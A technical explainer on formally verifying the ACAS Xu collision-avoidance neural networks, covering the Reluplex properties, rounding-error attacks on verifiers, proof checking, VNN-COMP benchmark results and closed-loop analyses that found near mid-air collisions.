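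Only properties 3 and 4 test the chosen advisory on more than one network, and both cover very small regions. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the volume of the full input range, and property 4 covers zero volume because it fixes the intruder's heading at a single value. The timing of the encounters is more informative than volume, which is a crude measure because most of the range consists of encounters where nothing dangerous can happen.

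In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more from at most 1,800 ft. They will be within 500 ft in under 0.7 seconds, and in that time a turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by at most some tens of feet. If they are at the same height, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision. In property 5, the intruder is already closer than 500 ft. An advisory can still make a difference in property 4, which leaves between about three and nine seconds, and in property 9, which leaves between about seven seconds and a little over a minute. The researchers probably chose extreme encounters because the right answer there is beyond dispute. A network that failed property 3 would be plainly defective, but passing it is weak evidence that the network avoids collisions.

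The team also tested robustness, meaning whether small changes to the input can change the advisory. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and let each of the five input values vary by up to δ, with δ between 0.01 and 0.1. Around three of the inputs, the advisory stayed the same at δ = 0.1. Around each of the other two, Reluplex proved the advisory stable at δ = 0.025 but found an input that changed it at δ = 0.05. Larger regions took much longer to check. For one input, the time rose from six seconds at δ = 0.01 to four hours at δ = 0.1.

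Testing five inputs reveals little about how a network behaves elsewhere. A stronger test would compare every possible input with its neighbours, but each query would need two copies of the network and so twice as many ReLU units. Katz and colleagues could do this only for small networks.

### What an UNSAT answer guarantees

If Reluplex works correctly, an UNSAT answer covers every combination of real numbers in the region, including those never simulated. The answer applies to only one network, one region and one decision, so it does not establish what happens in the closed loop.

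Some of the proofs do not even hold for a single decision of the complete system, which averages scores over several possible positions of the intruder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two positions are equally likely and both lie inside the region of property 3. At the first, strong left scores 1, clear of conflict 2 and strong right 5. At the second, strong right scores 1, clear of conflict 2 and strong left 5. The weak turns score above 3 at both. Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score at either position, as Reluplex proved, but its average is 2 and the strong turns average 3, so the system would issue clear of conflict.

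Properties that require one specific advisory to have the lowest score do not have this weakness. If strong right has the lowest score at every possible position, as property 5 requires, it also has the lowest total. However, the system adds online costs after it looks up the scores. These costs could change the result, and the queries did not include them.

### Rounding errors

Reluplex's correctness depends partly on its arithmetic. It uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the result of each operation is rounded. Solvers that must not make mistakes often use exact fractions instead, but Katz and colleagues estimated that this would be at least ten times slower, and a large query can involve millions of pivots. As a safeguard, Reluplex measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the equations from the originals if the error exceeded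 one millionth. Most experiments needed at most two such repairs. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not guarantee soundness", meaning that it could claim to have proved something false.

A wrong SAT answer is easy to catch by running the network on the supposed counterexample. All 130 proofs were UNSAT answers, which include no counterexample to test, so errors in them would be harder to catch.

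Later work showed that rounding can produce false proofs in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, meaning that in theory it always either proves a property or finds a counterexample. The property was that no slight change to an image would alter the class a network gave it. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property, and used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing class. Then they shifted that image's pixels by random amounts of less than a millionth until rounding in the running network changed its class.

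The attack was tested on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of the network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, it found an image that MIPVerify had declared impossible. The implementations computed the same network but rounded differently, and each had its own counterexamples. The attack succeeded most often, in half of the cases, against the implementation that used a faster method of calculation with larger rounding errors.

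In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues altered the network instead of the input. They exploited rounding errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier calculated.

Neither attack involved the ACAS Xu networks, and both relied on someone deliberately looking for failures. Jia and Rinard chose images for which the property held by the narrowest possible margin, whereas Katz and colleagues wrote their properties with no such aim. If the network prefers a turn by a wide margin throughout the region of property 3, tiny errors will not matter. But an UNSAT answer is the same whether that margin is wide or only a billionth. Jia and Rinard also mention that other researchers had seen Reluplex give occasional wrong results on large benchmarks.

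### Proofs that another program can check

In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested that a future solver could produce proofs for a separate program to check. In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this feature to Marabou, a later verifier from much of the same group, and tested it on the prototype networks (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*).

Marabou records an UNSAT answer as a tree. Each branching point is a split, and each leaf is a combination of cases that Marabou found impossible. For each leaf, Marabou stores a list of multipliers, one for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results to get a single equation that cannot hold within the limits on the variables. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

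The two-unit query for an output of at least 1.5 shows how this works. In the case where the first unit is active, the equations include

y − f₁ − f₂ = 0, f₁ − b₁ = 0 and b₁ − x = 0.

Adding the three equations, each with a multiplier of 1, gives y − f₂ − x = 0. But y is at least 1.5, f₂ is at most 0 and x is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at least 0.5 and cannot be zero. The checker needs only the three multipliers and a justification for the limit on f₂. That limit comes from the ReLU function, not from the linear equations alone, so Marabou stores it separately as a lemma with its own proof.

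Checking a leaf takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. The lack of division makes rounding less of a problem, and the checker is a much simpler program than the verifier.

Isac and colleagues ran four properties on each of the 45 networks, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them, with proofs that had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. The team then ran cvc5, a solver with more reliable arithmetic, on the rejected leaves, and it confirmed that each was impossible within 20 seconds. Marabou had therefore written some faulty proofs, but the tests exposed no wrong answers. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

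This is better evidence than the 2017 results had, but it has gaps. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts to record a proof, so the checker does not check that step. The team also switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and two years later proof production still worked with only some of the program's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). The checker could also contain mistakes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a new checker for Marabou's proofs. The researchers proved its central reasoning correct in Imandra, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

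Proof size is a harder problem. A single input is enough to prove a SAT answer, but an UNSAT proof has to cover every branch of the search tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the proof size, can grow exponentially with the number of units. Because verification is NP-complete, a method that always produced short UNSAT proofs would show that NP equals coNP. Most experts believe the two are different, though this hasn't been proved.

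Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that many of the lemmas stored in Marabou's original proofs play no part in the final contradictions. To shorten the proofs, their program works backwards from each leaf, marks the lemmas used to reach its contradiction and deletes the rest. It then looks for marked lemmas that the proof could do without. In the example above, the sum exceeds zero by 0.5. Without the lemma, f₂ could be as large as 1, the sum could fall to −0.5 and the contradiction would disappear, so the lemma has to stay. If the query had required an output of at least 2.5, the sum would be at least 0.5 even without the lemma, and the program could delete it.

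On the prototype networks, this reduced the average proof from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000, and the average time to check a proof from 66 seconds to 8. Verification itself took 11% longer. The smaller proofs also saved memory, which had become the main obstacle. With 16 GB of memory and five hours per query, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries and proved 82 properties. A version that deleted only the unused lemmas never ran out of memory and proved 107, though it timed out on 29 queries. One query either failed the proof check or ran out of memory, depending on the version, and the team suspects that the query is numerically unstable.

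Even a perfect proof describes the network as a function of real numbers, but aircraft software would round its calculations, so the mismatch that Jia and Rinard exploited would remain. They suggest several remedies. A verifier could allow for the worst possible rounding, but its result would then hold only for one specific way of running the network. Designers could instead restrict weights and intermediate values to a coarse set of numbers, so that the verifier and the aircraft compute exactly the same result.

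## From case study to standard benchmark for verifiers

The 45 prototype networks came with Reluplex's code, so anyone with a rival program could run it on the same files and compare times. In 2020, researchers set up an annual contest for such programs, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. In 2025, three programs solved every ACAS Xu problem in the competition, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, taking at most about two minutes on each.

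### How the later programs search

The two-unit network that illustrated Reluplex outputs the absolute value of x. It also shows how Reluplex's successors differ. Reluplex needed a split to prove that the output cannot reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

ReluVal, released in 2018, splits the inputs instead. It passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. With x between −1 and 1, each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the computed range for their sum is 0 to 2, which does not rule out 1.5. Splitting the input range at zero does rule it out, because in each half one of the units always outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. ReluVal also keeps formulas in terms of the inputs where it can, since ranges alone lose information. If one unit computes x + 1 and another computes x, their difference is exactly 1, but for x between 0 and 1 the two ranges allow any difference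 from 0 to 2.

Splitting inputs suits the ACAS Xu networks because each network has only five inputs. Halving the range of each input divides the input space into 32 boxes. Doing the same for a network that takes a small colour image as 3,072 inputs would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Marabou remained based on the simplex method and added ways to divide a query among several processors. Its developers also tested the first four properties on all 45 networks, a setup the competition later adopted.

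The program nnenum, from Stony Brook University, tracks the exact set of values that the network can produce. It describes this set with star sets, each made up of a centre point plus weighted combinations of fixed directions, with linear inequalities limiting the weights. The weighted sums in a layer turn one star set into another. A ReLU unit whose input can have either sign splits the set in two, so in the example nnenum would split the line from −1 to 1 at zero and follow both pieces to the output. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, so nnenum also tries coarser approximations and uses exact sets only where needed.

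The overall winner in both 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αb ≤ max(0, b) ≤ u(b − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, the upper lines for the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, so the output cannot reach 1.5 and the program needs no split. On larger networks, the program adjusts the slopes α to make the final limits as tight as possible. If the limits are still too loose, it splits a unit or an input range and calculates new limits for each part, a procedure called branch and bound. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once.

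### Ten days of computing and a two-minute limit

Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and a time limit. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers chose a limit of 116 seconds per instance to keep the benchmark within six hours.

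In 2025, nnenum, α,β-CROWN and George Mason University's NeuralSAT solved each of the 186 instances within the 116-second limit. The table uses that limit as an upper bound on their times and compares it with Reluplex's average time per network in 2017, leaving out the networks on which Reluplex timed out.

| Property | Reluplex, average per network | Reluplex's time divided by 116 seconds |
|---|---|---|
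| 1 | 2.7 h | 83 |
| 2 | 38 min | 20 |
| 3 | 11 min | 6 |
| 4 | 5 min | 3 |
| 5 | 5.4 h | 170 |
| 6 | 50 h | 1,550 |
| 7 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | 11 h | 340 |
| 9 | 28 h | 870 |
| 10 | 5.5 h | 170 |

The real speed-ups are larger wherever a program finished before the limit, but some of the gain comes from hardware. In 2025, nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. Even if Reluplex had used one processor and nnenum had made perfect use of all 64, adjusting for the number of processors would reduce the speed-up on property 6 only from a factor of 1,550 to about 24. Better algorithms must account for much of the remaining speed-up.

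### No instances left open

The table shows how many of the 186 instances a selection of programs solved each year. The 2026 results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Program | Main method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with splitting | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | Geometric enclosures (zonotopes) with splitting | 185 | 186 |
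| Vibecheck | Several, including bound propagation and star sets | – | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search combined with bounds | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 186 | 183 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 183 | 184 |
| NNV | Star sets | 110 | 177 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation, without proof | 161 | 157 |
| SuperSimple | Bound propagation without splitting | – | 92 |

In both years, the programs that solved every instance found that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. If Reluplex's 130 proofs and 36 violations were correct, the property holds in nine of the remaining 20 instances and fails in 11. Reluplex had timed out on five of those 20, and Katz and colleagues did not try the other 15.

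The benchmark still counts towards the main ranking, which includes every benchmark that at least half of the entrants vote for, but it no longer affects who wins. The organisers stopped awarding points for speed in 2025, so every program that solves all 186 instances gets the same score. In 2026, the top three programs overall each got full marks on ACAS Xu. One of them was Vibecheck, which two Stony Brook researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

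Small differences lower down the table may not mean much either. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, yet it solved three fewer instances in 2026. The benchmark still shows larger changes, such as NNV's rise from 110 to 177, and it exposes faults. Agate, a new program, returned 46 invalid counterexamples in 2026, and its developer traced them to a last-minute bug.

SuperSimple's developer entered it partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy, and suggested that a benchmark is largely solved if this simple program can handle almost every instance. SuperSimple solved only half of the ACAS Xu instances, so the benchmark still requires a proper search. Most current verifiers can do that search, and nine of the 13 entrants in 2026 solved at least 95% of the instances.

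### How sure are the 139 proofs?

The organisers check a claimed violation by running the network on the counterexample. They have no such check for a claim that a property holds, so they accept it unless another program finds a valid counterexample. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The penalty discourages guessing but cannot expose an error that every program shares.

SobolBox competes on ACAS Xu without proving anything. It samples the inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds do not violate it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because a worse input could lie between the samples. In 2026 SobolBox correctly reported that the property held in 115 instances, gave no wrong answers, and placed ahead of four other programs on ACAS Xu. The networks have only five inputs,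 so sampling covers the regions well enough to guess most of the answers. A program can therefore earn credit on these networks for correct answers it has not proved.

The 139 positive answers have better support than agreement alone. PyRAT, developed at the French research institute CEA-List, confirmed all of them in 2025 on a machine without a graphics processor. Its developers say its calculations remain valid despite floating-point rounding, which Jia and Rinard exploited in another verifier. That claim does not cover rounding in the network itself when it runs on an aircraft. Entrants also do not have to supply proofs that a separate program could check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

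### Why the benchmark lasted

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark largely because they are convenient to use. The files are public and already in the competition's standard formats. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, compared with 138 million for VGGNet16, an image classifier that the competition also uses. All 13 entrants in 2026 tried the ACAS Xu instances, whereas only four solved any VGGNet16 instances. Entrants vote on which benchmarks count, so a benchmark that every program can load has an advantage.

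The properties also make ACAS Xu useful as a benchmark. They refer to distances and headings that a reader can picture, while many other benchmarks only test whether tiny changes to an image's pixels can alter its label. The mix of true and false properties exposes verifiers that are biased towards either answer. Once several programs agree on all 186 answers, a developer can check a new verifier's results against them.

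Researchers have also made new problems from the old networks. Relusplitter, a method from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It targets units that are always active or always inactive, which verifiers can normally treat as simple linear functions. For example, a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 just outputs z. But z also equals

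2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

which has two units that switch on or off at z = 2, so a verifier may have to split them. The 2025 competition included 220 instances based on ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers, some of them rewritten in this way. The best program, α,β-CROWN, solved 171. A year later, it and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in a new selection.

Two more variants, "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu, appeared in 2026 with 50 instances each. Judging by their names, one compares pairs of networks and the other tests whether an output only rises or only falls as an input increases. Both use a new file format that can describe several networks, or several runs of the same network, in one query. Such a query could compare every input with its neighbours, which Katz and colleagues could do only for small networks.

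Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network's output satisfies a property when its inputs contain normally distributed noise. Their program divides the input space into boxes and uses bound propagation to label each box as safe, unsafe or undecided. If the noise is independent for each input, the probability of landing in a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within the box's range for that input. The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added together.

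In an invented example, the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.96, the unsafe boxes 0.01 and the undecided boxes 0.03, so the property holds with a probability between 0.96 and 0.99. To narrow this range, the program takes the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and uses them to choose where to cut the box. Li and colleagues report speed-ups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound across their benchmarks.

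A probability reflects flight conditions better than a yes-or-no answer, because sensors are noisy and real measurements are not spread evenly over a region. But it depends on the assumed noise, and it applies to a single decision, so it is not the probability of a near mid-air collision.

### Prototype or working system?

Descriptions of the benchmark often leave out where the networks came from. Both competition reports say the networks are "used to issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions", in the present tense and without the word "prototype". The reports also describe the competition's problems in general as real-world ones. A newcomer could easily conclude that aircraft use these networks.

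The organisers know the background. Stanley Bak co-wrote both reports, and the title of his 2022 paper with Tran describes the networks as a compression of an "ACAS Xu Early Prototype". The reports' wording is probably shorthand that nobody has revisited, since the 2025 and 2026 entries are identical. Most other entries name a proposer and explain why the problem matters, but the ACAS Xu entry does neither. Collins Aerospace describes its own benchmark, a set of networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, more carefully, as a realistic use case for "future avionics systems".

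Teaching material can leave the same impression. The MathWorks guide to the ACAS Xu networks has "Verify and Deploy" in its title. In software tools, "deploy" often just means producing code that can run on a chosen device, but in aviation it suggests equipment in service.

The published ACAS Xu standard and ACAS Xa both use tables. Some people also make the stronger claim that modern versions of ACAS X use neural networks, which is wrong for both systems.

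### What faster solving measures

Shorter times on ACAS Xu are good evidence that verifiers have become better at searching small ReLU networks with few inputs, but they are a poor guide to performance on other networks. In 2025, nnenum solved every ACAS Xu instance but only 23 of 180 in a benchmark of image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs, while α,β-CROWN solved 153. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 instances in a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers that its proposer had selected partly for difficulty.

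Faster verification also doesn't improve the properties, which are the same ten that Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017. At least 35 of the 47 violations concern property 2, which they later decided was stricter than necessary. The competition also applies properties 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. These networks cover situations where the aircraft have at least a minute before they reach the same height. Both properties require an alert, but staying silent may be the right decision. The 47 violations are therefore not a count of defects, though the properties still work for comparing verifiers, which only requires that each question has a definite answer.

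The description of cersyve, a newer benchmark, notes that the ACAS Xu properties cover only part of the state space. The cersyve networks include a model of how the controlled system moves, and a verifier must show that, from every safe state within set limits, the system will still be safe after the next step.

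## Do verified networks avoid collisions? Tests of the closed loop

A network can satisfy a property about a single decision and still lead the aircraft into a collision. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on and the network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right a second later, then another strong left. Each advisory satisfies a property that requires an alert, but the ownship's heading stays within 3 degrees of its original course, and the aircraft collide. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the ten Reluplex properties "only sanity checks".

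Closed-loop analysis runs the networks inside a model of how the aircraft move. A proof has to cover every sequence of decisions the networks can produce, and it holds only for aircraft that move as the model assumes.

### Searching backwards from a collision

In 2022 Bak and Tran set out to prove that the prototype networks avoid near mid-air collisions (NMACs) throughout their operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory at once and at exactly the right turn rate, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. A proof under such easy conditions would have been only a first step, but a failure is more telling because a noisy sensor, a slow response or a swerving intruder could not have caused it.

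Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, just beyond the networks' range. It ends in an NMAC if the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s.

An encounter can involve more than a hundred decisions in a row, so analysing the networks layer by layer would be very slow. Bak and Tran avoided this by modifying the system to round the relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds to a grid before passing them to the network at each decision. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the program can run it on each one. Jia and Rinard had already used rounding to check single decisions. The approach works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few input variables.

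The search works backward from collisions. The program divides all the unsafe states into small sets and calculates, for each set, where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if a given advisory brought them there. It runs the networks on every grid point in that earlier set, keeps the points that produce that advisory, and then goes back another second. If no earlier states remain for a set, no encounter can end in that set. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, it has found a complete path from a valid start to an NMAC.

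That path comes from the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay it from the same starting point with the original, unrounded networks. If the aircraft stay apart in the replay, Bak and Tran refine the grid and search again. They prove that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds an NMAC in the original system.

The first grid had steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. It divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 sets, one for each combination of 4 positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical movement. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a path to an NMAC. These cases also ended in NMACs when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks.

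### A turn into the intruder's path

Bak and Tran describe one counterexample as particularly concerning. Both aircraft are at the same height. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s (78 mph), and the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 ft/s (750 mph), on a course that would cross about 13,000 ft behind the ownship.

The table shows the encounter at selected seconds. The last column is an addition to Bak and Tran's trace, calculated by applying the closest-approach formula from the networks' training to the positions in the trace.

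| Time | Distance to intruder | Direction from the ownship's nose | Advisory | Miss distance if the ownship flew straight from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | 165° left | Clear of conflict | 4,260 ft |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | 166° left | Weak right | 4,260 ft |
| 17 s | 44,683 ft | 179° right | Weak right | 2,800 ft |
| 29 s | 32,849 ft | 160° right | Weak right | 1,400 ft |
| 44 s | 17,846 ft | 136° right | Weak right | 410 ft |
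| 54 s | 7,604 ft | 120° right | Strong right | 170 ft |
| 58 s | 3,418 ft | 107° right | Weak right | 120 ft |
| 61 s | 254 ft | 77° right | Strong right | – |

The system correctly does nothing for the first seven seconds. It then begins a weak right turn, away from the intruder's current position but towards where it is heading. By 17 seconds the turn has put the intruder on the ownship's right, but the system keeps turning right. At 44 seconds it is too late to escape by flying straight. The advisory strengthens at 54 seconds, weakens at 58 and strengthens again at 60. At 61 seconds the aircraft are 254 ft apart, and the ownship has turned through almost 90 degrees. If the ownship had ignored every advisory, the intruder would have missed it by more than 4,000 ft.

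The trace does not show why the turn continued. One possible reason is that the scores are weighted toward repeating the previous advisory, which here would have prolonged a mistake.

### The other failures

The paper gives full traces for four counterexamples, including this one.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Final separation | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crosses from the left | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | Turned right as soon as the intruder came into range |
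| Intruder overtakes from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | Turned right into the intruder's path |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 499 ft | Kept turning right in the final seconds |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | Switched from weak left to strong right 16 seconds before the end |

In Bak and Tran's own model of the crossing case, the system had enough time to get clear but turned the wrong way. If the ownship had begun a weak left turn in the same second and held it, the aircraft would have stayed about 2,700 ft apart. Bak and Tran instead suggest that the ownship is too slow to get clear in time and that a longer range might solve the problem.

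The slow-intruder case matters most in practice because the aircraft fly at ordinary speeds, 76 mph for the ownship and 266 mph for the intruder. The aircraft start on a collision course, and the system commands a weak left turn for 86 seconds. It then switches to strong right when the intruder is 4,852 ft away and almost directly behind. In that second, the intruder's bearing changes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. These directions are less than two degrees apart, but their numeric values are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the switch. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the aircraft would have stayed about 700 ft apart.

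### Where Bak and Tran could prove safety

Many of the failures combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the speeds. With the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, the search went through 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes and found no path to an NMAC. When they lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the search found the fast-ownship case. When they limited only the intruder's speed, it found the slow-intruder case.

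The proof therefore covers speeds that few unmanned aircraft reach. 1,000 ft/s is 682 mph, roughly the speed of sound at 30,000 ft. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, so an operator relying on it would also have to round the inputs to the networks. Bak and Tran see rounding as a possible route to certification because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

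The model also checks the separation only once a second. In the proved speed range, two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 ft/s and cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so an NMAC could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran mention an established way to cover the time between checks, but they did not apply it. The counterexamples still hold, because in each of them the aircraft are too close at the moment of a check.

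### Did the network or the table cause the failures?

Bak and Tran searched for failures only in the networks, not in the prototype table, which is not public. Their results therefore don't show whether compression introduced the failures. If the table also advises a right turn when the intruder overtakes from behind and to the left, the fault lies in the table, not the compression. The paper's title, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, is true either way, but a reader could easily take it to mean that compression made a safe system unsafe.

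The slow-intruder case gives some reason to suspect the network. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, so a correct table should hold the same scores for both, but a network's structure doesn't force its outputs to match at those two values. This is only an inference, and tables can also have faults. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

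Someone with access to the table could settle the matter fairly easily. The table already rounds every state to a grid point, so they would only need to replace each run of the network in the backward search with a lookup.

### The first proofs, for HCAS and VCAS

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had obtained closed-loop proofs for simpler systems. Parts of ACAS X were still in development and not publicly available, so they wrote open-source stand-ins. VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises turns. They computed a table for each by dynamic programming and trained networks on it. The nine VCAS networks gave the table's advisory in 94.9% of states, and the 40 HCAS networks did so in 97.9%. To keep HCAS manageable, they fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s.

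Their method works forwards. It divides the possible states into cells and uses ReluVal to find every advisory the network could issue in each cell. It then marks the cells at the edge of the system's range, where an encounter can begin. For each marked cell, it calculates where the aircraft could be a second later, allowing any of the cell's possible advisories at any point in the cell, and marks every cell they could reach. It repeats this step until an NMAC cell is marked or the set of marked cells stops changing. If the set stops changing with no NMAC cell marked, the system is safe for all future time, because another second leads to no new cells.

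The method marks too many cells, since a real network issues only one advisory at each point. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a marked NMAC cell may be a false alarm. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes a related weakness in solver-based methods, which handle only discrete steps and linear regions, while aircraft move continuously along curves. Bak and Tran's backward search is exact for the rounded system, so it is much better at finding real counterexamples.

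The VCAS analysis used 653,600 cells and assumed that the intruder flies level. If the ownship accelerates exactly as expected after each advisory, the aircraft are at least 390 ft apart vertically when they first lose horizontal separation. When the acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², the guaranteed separation fell to 101 ft, just above the 100-ft limit. The proof failed when the difference could reach 6 ft/s².

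The proof also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. With an intruder just above, the system advises a descent. If the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb, the ownship passes above the intruder and the system may switch to "climb". By then the pilot may have begun to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal and keeps the previous advisory in force. Under this rule, no NMAC was reachable even with the delay.

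HCAS took far more computing, with 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 processor-hours. With exact turn rates and an intruder that never turns, the analysis guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft. The proof failed if the turn rates varied even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new version tolerated turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second in either direction, but it issued alerts more often.

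They could not prove HCAS safe when the intruder's position had errors of up to 5%. With these errors, the networks could issue either a strong left or a strong right turn in many cells, regardless of the previous advisory, so the analysis could not rule out a zigzag like the one in the opening example. As a remedy, they proposed stronger penalties for reversals or a rule like the one for VCAS, but they did not report a proof with either.

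Initial attempts with both aircraft at the same speed failed as well. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that no guarantee is possible if the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship, because it could chase the ownship down. The ownship is slightly faster in the HCAS proof, whereas the intruder is faster in all four of Bak and Tran's traces. When Bak and Tran tested the prototype networks at the two HCAS speeds, their search proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds.

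### A test that included the table

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues used the same forward method to compare networks directly with the lookup table. They worked with an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft, whose horizontal table has 121 million states and takes up about 2 GB. They trained 50 networks on this table. Together, the networks take up 792 kB and give the table's advisory in 94.4% of states.

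They first tested single decisions. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into blocks and used Marabou to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout each block, including between the grid points. Across a sample of 36,375 blocks from 45 networks, the median network matched the table over 99.66% of the volume and the worst over 67.03%.

The closed-loop analysis fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s. A first attempt with 6.86 million cells was inconclusive, but one with 34.6 million cells proved the networks safe. The networks can therefore disagree with the table in individual states without causing an NMAC, though good individual decisions don't guarantee avoiding one.

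Irfan and colleagues then analysed the original lookup table in the same way, taking advisories from its stored scores. The table below gives the separation, in feet, that the analysis could guarantee for each. A figure below 500 means the analysis could not rule out an NMAC.

| Possible error in turn rates | Intruder may arrive from above or below: table | Same: networks | Intruder at the same height throughout: table | Same: networks |
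|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1°/s | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2°/s | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3°/s | – | – | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4°/s | – | – | 485 | 922 |
| 0.5°/s | – | – | 460 | 820 |

In every case where the analysis proved the table safe, it also proved the networks safe. This is the best available evidence that compression need not make a collision-avoidance table less safe. It does not show that the networks are safer, because the figures are lower limits from a method that marks too many cells, and the table's jagged boundaries may make its limits looser than the networks'. The comparison also covers only one pair of speeds and uses a different table from the one behind the prototype networks, so it does not explain Bak and Tran's failures.

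### Ten scenarios with the prototype networks

Two earlier studies had tested the prototype networks in a closed loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) obtained partial guarantees but no complete proof. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, January 2021) defined ten encounters in which the aircraft would collide if neither turned. Both aircraft are at the same height, so only the five networks for a τ of zero are used. In nine encounters the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because traffic rules normally keep opposing traffic at different heights, and in the tenth they meet head-on.

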